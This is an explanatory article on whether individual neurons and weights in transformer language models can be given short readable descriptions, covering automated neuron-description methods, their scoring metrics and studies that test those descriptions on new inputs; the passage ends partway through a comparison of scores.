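# Whether individual neurons and weights in transformers can be given short, readable descriptions

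## Neurons, weights and what counts as a description

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other current language models. It computes with weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and activations, which are numbers that change with every text the model processes. Mechanistic interpretability studies what these numbers do. One of its basic questions is whether a person could describe a single neuron or weight with a sentence, a rule or a few lines of code that would hold on every input. In ordinary models, the evidence that this is possible is mixed for neurons and poor for weights. The evidence is better for models whose training forces most weights to zero.

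### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Every position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a vector standing for the token at that position. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token. One coordinate of the vector is a residual channel. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

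$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the two bracketed terms are what the two halves of layer $k$ add. Attention carries information between positions, so a model about to close a string can look up which kind of quotation mark opened it. Attention computes how much each earlier position should count and adds up their contributions accordingly.

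The other half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately, and it contains the neurons. A plain neuron, the kind in the original transformer, computes

$$a = f(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at that position (after some rescaling), $w$ is a reading vector with one weight per residual channel, and $b$ is a constant. The activation function $f$ is in the simplest case ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds $a$ times its writing vector to the residual stream. By the definition that Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use, a neuron fires when its activation is positive.

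### A neuron with three weights

As a made-up example, a neuron might read three channels. The first is 1 when the current token is a digit, the second is 1 when the previous token was a digit, and the third is 1 inside quotation marks. The weights are 2, 1 and −4, the constant is −1, and $f$ is ReLU.

| Current token | Inputs | Weighted sum plus constant | Activation | Activation with the third weight at zero |
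|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit after a digit | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Word after a digit | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit in quotation marks | 1, 0, 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Digit after a digit, in quotation marks | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Word in quotation marks | 0, 0, 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Someone watching this neuron would write "fires on digits outside quotation marks". The third weight needs a different description because it matters on digits inside quotation marks, where the neuron doesn't fire. A list of the texts that make the neuron fire would therefore never show what this weight does. The second weight matters only on a digit that follows another digit outside quotation marks.

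Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined a neuron that fires mostly on numbers, in a small model where about 99% of the weights are zero. Each of the neuron's nine nonzero input weights received its own description. Some descriptions concern single digits, and others concern two-digit or three-digit numbers. Neurons in ordinary models have far more nonzero weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and each neuron has thousands of weights.

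Llama's neurons are also not of the plain kind. Most current models use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors:

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the number. It behaves much like ReLU but dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) lists OLMo and Llama among the models that use this formula, and Google's Gemma as using a close variant. A gated neuron writes its output as before, so it has two reading vectors and one writing vector.

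A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, because the second factor can have either sign. If the gate's sum is 3 and the other sum is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its writing vector instead of adding it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each gated neuron as two units, one per sign. A description written only from positive activations may miss half of what such a neuron does.

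### Switching a unit off

Ablation means switching a unit off and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the unit to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average value over some body of text, which removes the unit's information about the particular input but keeps its usual contribution. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that zero ablation is simpler but may put the model into states that never occur in normal operation. For example, 0 is an unusual value for a neuron that usually sits at 3. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use mean ablation, with the average taken over the model's training text.

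Researchers measure the damage in two ways. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over positions. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22, and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. Lower is better. KL divergence ignores what really came next and compares the model's predictions before ablation, $p$, with those after it, $q$:

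$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible and ablation moves their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.19 whichever token follows. The loss rises by 0.47 if the first token follows, but falls by 0.92 if the second does, because ablation made that token more likely. So KL divergence shows where a unit changes the predictions, and the change in loss shows whether the model does worse without it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use KL divergence to find the positions where a weight matters and the change in loss to score its description.

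A unit can contribute to a behavior even if removing it alone has little effect. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Zeroing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while zeroing six random neurons gave values near zero. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, apparently because the other five still promote the same words.

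### When, what and effect

A description can cover three separate things about a unit:

- *When it matters.* For a neuron, this usually means the positions where it fires. For a weight, it means the positions where removing it changes the prediction.
- *What it computes.* This is the actual number the unit produces for a given input.
- *What it does to the output.* This is which next tokens become more or less likely because of it.

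For the made-up neuron, "digits outside quotation marks" describes *when* it is active. "Outside quotation marks, 2 on a digit that follows a digit and 1 on any other digit; 0 everywhere else" describes *what* value it takes. The neuron's effect depends on its writing vector, which the table leaves out, so the neuron might make a percent sign more likely or less likely.

Most published neuron descriptions concern how a neuron responds to its input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define the goal of such a description as a readable approximation of the function from input to activation, which covers *what* the neuron computes. However, several of the scores they compare treat activations as either on or off, so they test only *when* the neuron is active. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim state that they measure only when a weight is active, and that this does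 not fully describe its role.

In other work, descriptions also cover the neuron's effect on the model's output. *ADAG* (2026) uses two separate prompts to have a language model describe first which features of a text make the neuron fire, and then what the neuron does to the output, based on scores from −10 to 10 for how strongly it promoted or suppressed each possible next token. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses one prompt to get a description of both the neuron's triggers and its effects in one or two sentences.

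A neuron can fire reliably on a concept even if nothing later in the model uses that signal. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore tests descriptions in two ways. The first test checks whether the neuron fires on the strings the description picks out, and the second intervenes on the neuron to see whether the model uses it for that concept. Passing the first test shows only that the neuron encodes the concept.

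### The forms a description can take

The most common form of description is a phrase or a sentence. Feldhus and Kopf give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical examples. When one sentence isn't enough, the description can be a list. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a single neuron of Llama-3.1-8B in several sentences, including one about instructions to carry out actions in an exact order and one about the word "succession".

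A rule is a stricter kind of description. One neuron in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, follows a rule of the form "A4 was just played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules by fitting small decision trees, which check up to four conditions about the game in sequence. Each path through a tree that ends in "on" is a chain of ANDs, and the whole tree is an OR of those chains.

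Strictest of all is a predicate, a piece of code that returns true or false at each token position. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim print this one for a weight in a model of Python code:

```python
def condition(tokens, pos):
    return tokens[pos].strip() in ['import', 'from']
```

A computer can run a short test on neighbouring tokens over millions of tokens, without anyone having to interpret it. But such tests can express less than descriptions in ordinary language. For example, a person can apply the description "mentions of a person", but no short test on neighbouring tokens captures it.

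A description, whatever its form, has to be short. Otherwise the question would be trivial, because each neuron's equation, with all the weights filled in, already describes it perfectly.

A description should also hold on all inputs, which is harder than holding on one task. Gao and colleagues found a "quote detector" and a "quote type classifier" among the neurons that their model uses to close strings in Python. When they checked the parts of this mechanism against the model's whole training distribution, only some kept a single meaning. Since nobody can test every input, the practical substitute is held-out text, text that played no role in writing or choosing the description.

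Finally, a description must be specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pets and test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" covers every picture that makes the neuron fire, so a test that looks only at those pictures gives it a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't fire on half of the animals. "Dog" has the opposite fault, because the neuron fires on every dog but also on the cat, which the description leaves out. Only a score that penalises both errors picks out "pet". Descriptions of weights can also be too broad. The predicate "always true" would account for all of a weight's effect but give the reader no information. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any predicate that holds at more than half of all positions, which is a fairly generous limit.

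### Why neurons, and why many researchers left them

Neurons and weights are attractive to study because they are the model's own parts. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot establish that it lacks one. A readable account of every part might show that an ability is absent. Weights have the further advantage that researchers can read them without choosing text to run the model on. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives this as a reason to study weights, since the choice of text can bias the result.

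There is also reason to expect neurons to be easier to describe than residual channels. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a neuron a natural unit of computation. Nothing similar singles out one residual channel in an ordinary model, where a concept can lie along any direction in the residual stream.

Most neurons are hard to describe briefly because they respond to more than one concept. Barez and colleagues describe the ideal case as a neuron whose activation is large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and where changing that activation pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Such a neuron is monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts and influences the output for each. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons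 by spreading each concept over several neurons.

If concepts lie across neurons, one remedy is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that takes a vector of activations $h$ from the model and re-expresses it with a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}} z$$

Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term keeps the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to the original. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and researchers describe features the same way they describe neurons. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as $h$ has entries, so concepts that shared a neuron can get separate features. Features scored better than neurons on automated tests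 of interpretability, and much of the field switched to them.

SAEs have drawbacks too. According to Arora and colleagues, the reconstruction is imperfect and leaves an error that nobody can interpret, one concept may split across several features, and each model needs extra training runs. Gao and colleagues add that a mechanism traced through learned features may partly reflect the choice of features, not only the model.

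Some researchers have since gone back to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, relatives of the SAE that are trained to imitate a whole MLP layer. Across 13 public transcoders, features that closely match a single neuron made up around half of the active features in late layers. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features on the texts that activate them most strongly, but did noticeably worse over their full range of activations. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations is therefore likely to look better than it is.

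## Describing a neuron from the text that activates it

The most direct way to describe a neuron is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Researchers used to do this by hand, but it takes minutes per neuron and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so since 2023 they have mostly used language models instead.

### Describe, predict, score

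Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set up the procedure that most later work follows. They studied GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and used the much larger GPT-4 to write and check the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, lay out the steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the 20 passages with the highest activations.
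2. Show GPT-4 these passages with their activations and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some passages, this time without the activations, and have it predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

With real activations $a_i$ and predictions $s_i$, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

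where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

For example, the made-up neuron with three weights had activations of 1, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on its six inputs. Someone who knows only the description "fires on digits outside quotation marks" would predict 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which scores 0.93. The broader description "fires on digits" scores 0.46 because it wrongly predicts firing on the two quoted digits. If the test text contains no quoted digits, both descriptions score 0.90, so the choice of test passages can affect the score as much as the description does.

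Scoring a description only on random passages is awkward in practice because many neurons fire rarely, so a handful of passages may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the neuron most strongly, and later studies used the same mixture.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, and a description with that score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and most of the well-described neurons weren't very interesting.

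A neuron may score low because it has no short description or because GPT-4 failed to find one. GPT-4 was certainly part of the problem, since humans wrote better descriptions and scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its first attempt. However, Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for weighted combinations of neurons that would be easy to describe, and these averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The search optimised for this score, so the comparison favours the combinations. Still, GPT-4 wrote and tested the descriptions in both cases, so its weakness can't be the whole reason that single neurons did badly.

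### Every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B

In the largest follow-up, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers collected passages from a large set of chatbot conversations and from 10 billion tokens of web text. Because Llama's neurons are gated, the researchers described positive and negative activations separately. The two sides are sometimes related. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive on "eastern Sierra" and "east coast".

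The main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best one. A version of GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned for the task, wrote 25 candidates per neuron. A small Llama model, fine-tuned to predict activations from descriptions, then scored each candidate. Candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. In an example with five candidates, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86. With only descriptions like the first, the neuron would have seemed impossible to describe. The whole process cost roughly $21,000, or about 4.6 cents per neuron.

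On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average. Descriptions by a human expert, one of the paper's authors, averaged 0.55. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could use the score to revise a description, but tried only about three per neuron, while the automatic method tried 25.

These numbers depend heavily on the model that makes the predictions. When Choi and colleagues replaced their fine-tuned predictor with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B, the averages fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert. The ordinary model may be bad at the task, and the fine-tuned one may have learned links between wordings and activations that no human reader would see, a risk Choi and colleagues acknowledge. It's unclear which model's averages are closer to what a person could achieve using the descriptions.

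A bigger concern is that Choi and colleagues tested each description on the 20 held-out passages that activated the neuron most strongly and only 5 random ones, so the 0.61 figure mostly measures how well a description fits the neuron's strongest activations. They also observed that neurons with a large influence on a particular output often had activations weaker than these, where the descriptions may not apply.

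### Letting a judge sort the examples

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, and it can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a predictor that marks the word "stop" wherever it appears. Its predictions can correlate highly with the neuron's activations even if the context is wrong.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed tests that need less compute and use a language model to judge descriptions. In detection, the model is given a description of a unit and a few passages, and picks out the passages that activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the unit. Each unit is tested on 100 passages where it is active and 100 where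 it is inactive. The active passages are drawn equally from each tenth of the unit's activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. The score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing gives 0.5.

With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, detection costs $588 per 100,000 units and fuzzing $676, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of activation prediction. The two cheaper methods don't seem much less accurate. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for activation prediction, and 0.59 for detection.

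Paulo and colleagues designed the tests for SAE features but also ran them on neurons. They counted a neuron as active at a position only if it was among the most active neurons there. The table gives median scores.

| Units described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random descriptions, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Features of an untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B neurons, when among the top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
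| Gemma-2-9B neurons, when among the top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B SAE features (131,000) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B SAE features (262,000) | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The Llama neurons did about as well as features with random weights, which seems hard to reconcile with the 0.61 that Choi and colleagues reported for neurons of nearly the same model. The two scores are on different scales, and Choi and colleagues picked the best of 25 descriptions. But the most likely reason for much of the gap is that one test concentrates on the strongest activations while the other covers the whole range.

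Paulo and colleagues saw this effect in SAE features. For one feature, a description written from the passages that activated it most strongly was about buffers, things that separate or protect, and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A description written from passages of all strengths added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95 and 0.93. Sampling more widely doesn't always help, though. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest passages produced a clear description that scored 0.89 on both tests, while passages of all strengths produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance.

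### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description can also fail because the neuron is polysemantic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found that they typically fired in multiple unrelated contexts. People or models describing such a neuron may each choose a different context. The website Neuronpedia lists two descriptions of one GPT-2 Small neuron, written with the same prompting method. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5 wrote about a particular NBA player and repeated numerals.

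One method, from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning and has a language model describe each group. One test case was neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic". Its groups included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

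To score a description, PRISM compares the neuron's activations on text written to fit the description with its activations on control text. The score is the chance that the fitting text gets the higher activation, so 0.5 is again chance level. For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, while the single descriptions from Bills and colleagues averaged 0.64. Much of that advantage comes from having five tries. When the researchers shuffled descriptions between neurons, so that none should fit, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average PRISM description also scored 0.65, about the same as the single descriptions.

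*NeuronScope* lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. GPT-4o first writes rough descriptions from the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, then splits them into separate conditions. A clustering step merges conditions that mean nearly the same thing, and one description represents each cluster. GPT-4o then rewrites that description up to five times, using the correlation score as feedback. The study covered four layers in each of three models, with 200 neurons per layer.

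| Model | Descriptions per neuron (layer averages) | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting helped in every layer tested. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also report gains over one-shot descriptions, including for neurons in weight-sparse transformers. Their system proposes competing descriptions and writes new prompts to test them, so it isn't limited to previously collected passages.

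The counts in NeuronScope are less reliable than the scores. The 200 neurons studied in each layer were the ones that fired most often, and they may well respond to more things than a typical neuron does. The method can also count one concept several times. It gave neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town or city in the world. The third covers the other two, since Rolla is a town in Missouri. The older method of Choi and colleagues had listed eight American cities for the same neuron, from Corvallis to Orono. All eight are university towns, so "university towns" might describe the neuron as well as NeuronScope's three sentences do.

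Neuron 8893 in the same layer started with 16 conditions, which NeuronScope reduced to six descriptions. They include the start of a comment in Python, the start of a comment line in any code, plus signs that mark added lines, and faulty code. Even a list twice as long would be short next to the neuron's thousands of weights, but anyone can make a list fit better by adding items, until it becomes a catalogue of the passages they looked at. An item should count only if it improves predictions on held-out text. NeuronScope's score is defined for one description at a time, so it doesn't show how much each item adds to the others. The scores of Paulo and colleagues don't account for length.

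A list of a dozen tested items could still be a usable description of *when* a neuron fires, but it would be a poor account of what the neuron stands for. The neuron passes a single number to later layers, and that number doesn't show which of the twelve items activated it. Longer lists also increase the total number of descriptions a model needs. At five per neuron, Llama-3.1-8B would need more than two million.

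### Neurons that fire almost everywhere

All of these methods assume that a neuron is usually inactive, so that the passages that activate it most strongly show what it is for. But some neurons fire on most tokens. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examined the 3,072 neurons in the final MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Seven of them, four of which are shown here, fired on 79% to 91% of tokens.

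| Neuron | Share of tokens | Fires especially on | Seldom fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.4% | "and", "but", "also" in mid-clause | clause boundaries |
| 2460 | 86.0% | "an", "into", "per" in prepositional phrases | "According to" |
| 2361 | 84.1% | "that", "while", "neither" | "There", "United" |
| 2600 | 79.2% | dollar signs, dates, names | "natural", "social", abstract adjectives |

Balogh didn't build descriptions from top passages, but neuron 2600 illustrates how that method could fail. Suppose its strongest passages were full of dollar signs, dates and names, and such tokens made up a tenth of the text. A describer would write "money, dates and names". That description would be right on the tenth of tokens where it correctly predicts firing and the 21% where the neuron is silent, or about 31% in total. The empty description "fires on everything" would be right on 79%. A useful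 description of this neuron has to start from the tokens where it is silent, and its strongest passages contain very little information about those.

Detection also has trouble with a neuron that fires on 80% of tokens. Such a neuron will fire somewhere in practically every 32-token passage, the length that Paulo and colleagues used, so the judge has almost no passages without activity to tell apart from the rest. Their rule of counting only the most active neurons at each position avoids this, but detection then tests when the neuron is strong compared with its neighbours instead of when it fires.

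The firing rates also depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as firing. Balogh counts any activation more than 0.1 from zero in either direction, which includes some slightly negative values, so neuron 2123 fires on 71% of tokens. But its activations fall into two groups, one centred near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5, and only 11% of tokens produce an activation above 1. Depending on the threshold, the neuron could be described as firing on most text or as fairly selective.

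Balogh gives readable roles to 27 of the layer's neurons, including these, and thinks the other 3,000 or so cannot be read individually. The evidence comes from one layer of one small model, on encyclopedia text only.

### What a record of firing leaves out

These descriptions depend on the text the researchers sampled. Paulo and colleagues ran a large SAE for Gemma-2-9B on 10 million tokens from one web collection, and 15% of its features never fired. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. If a neuron has two triggers and the sample contains only one, the neuron will look as if it has only that trigger. Descriptions can also fail when researchers test them on a new dataset.

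Even perfect knowledge of when a neuron fires would not show what it causes. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might tell later layers to expect a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. Bills and colleagues had a test for this. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how far the model's output moved, compared with mean ablation:

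$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the average activation}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the neuron's activations, and 0 means they do no better than its average activation. The test took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they judged a reasonable substitute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found little causal effect even for the most confident of these descriptions.

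High activations of neuron 2123 reliably mark tokens where the model's prediction of the next token seems uncertain, such as fragments of words, but setting the neuron to zero changes the model's perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) by less than 0.1%.

An SAE feature can also have a simple effect on the model's output without a simple pattern in the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. A description written from the passages that activate it scored only 0.6 on detection.

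## Testing descriptions on new inputs

A description of a neuron can fit every passage a researcher has examined and still be wrong about the next one. Several studies have looked for such failures, either by testing the description on new text or by changing the neuron's activation and checking whether the model's output changes as the description predicts.

### One unit, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a well-known failure in BERT, an older Google language model that can turn a whole sentence into one vector. The paper studies single entries of that vector, which it calls neurons, though each is a residual channel after the last layer, not a unit of an MLP.

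The Quora questions that activated unit 221 most strongly were about the meaning of a song. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most were about events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only one of these collections would have thought the unit's role was clear, but would have been wrong about it.

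The researchers then took sets of ten sentences from four collections and had two annotators look for patterns in each set. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that strongly activated a unit, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. So most of the patterns were real, but they didn't carry over from one collection to another. A unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four.

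Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and a simple classifier can usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns, with one reporting an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

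Random directions in the vector space produced patterns as often as single units did, in 27 of 33 sets. This is unsurprising for residual channels, but the study didn't test MLP neurons, so the figure of 2.5 patterns doesn't apply to them. Even so, researchers could mistakenly treat one collection of text as representative of all language when describing any unit.

Some of BERT's units did behave consistently. For 23% to 30% of pairs of a unit and a common word, the word's frequency within one collection rose or fell steadily as the unit's activation increased. Only 1.9% of pairs passed this check in all four collections, but chance would produce far fewer, since it gives 1.7% in a single collection.

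### Whether the neuron fires where it should

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL in OpenAI's describe-predict-score study. The researchers picked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, so they tested the method's best results. They read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

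One test checked whether a description was too broad. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. The neuron should fire on all of them. A second test checked whether the description was too narrow. It searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them.

Let $D$ be the set of inputs that the description covers and $N$ the set on which the neuron fires. Vertical bars count the members of a set, and $D \cap N$ contains the inputs that belong to both. Then

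$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap N|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap N|}{|N|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|D \cap N|}{|D| + |N|}$$

Precision is low if the description is too broad, and recall is low if it is too narrow. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

The 300 descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. The neurons did not activate on about a third of the words that should have activated them according to their descriptions, and the descriptions missed half of the strings that did activate them. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions do contain real information about the neurons.

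The test counts any positive activation as firing, which may be too strict because GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from the strongest activations. When the researchers instead fitted a threshold to each neuron, F1 rose only to 0.60.

Some of the errors suggest better descriptions. GPT-4 had described one neuron as firing on days of the week. It fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening", but not on a "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and most of the days it missed didn't follow "on". Another neuron, described as firing on "small or minor changes", fired about as strongly on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". Among 100 descriptions that the researchers inspected by hand, they found at least six where the neuron also fired on the opposite of what was described. More often, the unexpected strings formed a coherent concept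 unrelated to the description, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

Descriptions with these faults could score above 0.8 because the original score used just five passages that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score drops only if some passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of finding one among five random passages is about 0.5%, so the faulty description will almost always look perfect.

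Vague wording made the descriptions harder to test. More than 30% of all the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It also isn't clear whether a neuron described as firing on "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" should fire on a question mark. The researchers suggest writing descriptions as code instead.

### Whether the model uses the neuron

The same study also tested whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their descriptions imply. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL answers 2024. The researchers ran the model on this prompt but replaced the neuron's activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. This test, called an interchange intervention, is more specific than ablation because it tests for a particular new answer.

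The researchers chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that cover 27% of GPT-4's descriptions, and built two tasks for each concept. For each task, they intervened on increasingly large groups of neurons, selected by GPT-4's descriptions, at random, or by how closely a neuron's activations tracked the relevant words.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Neurons chosen by descriptions about numbers changed it more often than random ones, but much less often than neurons whose activations tracked the words. So the tasks depended on identifiable neurons, but GPT-4's descriptions did not identify them reliably.

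The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer in the predicted way. One neuron among hundreds of thousands is unlikely to do this alone, even if its description is accurate. The six neurons that Llama uses after "an" would each fail such a test, although together they have a large effect. The result for groups is therefore stronger evidence against the descriptions than the result for single neurons.

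### Three descriptions of one neuron

The choice of score can determine which description ranks highest. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens and has three proposed descriptions. Description A is true of 80 of those 100 tokens and 20 others. Description B is true of all 100 tokens and 900 others. Description C is true of no tokens.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens it covers | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
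| Covered tokens on which the neuron fires | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.10 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.30 | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of tokens on which the description is right about whether the neuron fires. C is wrong on the 100 tokens where the neuron fires and right on the other 9,900, so its accuracy is 99%, higher than B's, even though it contains no information. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on firing tokens and the accuracy on silent ones. It gives C only 50%, but it ranks B above A because B's 900 errors are only 9% of the silent tokens.

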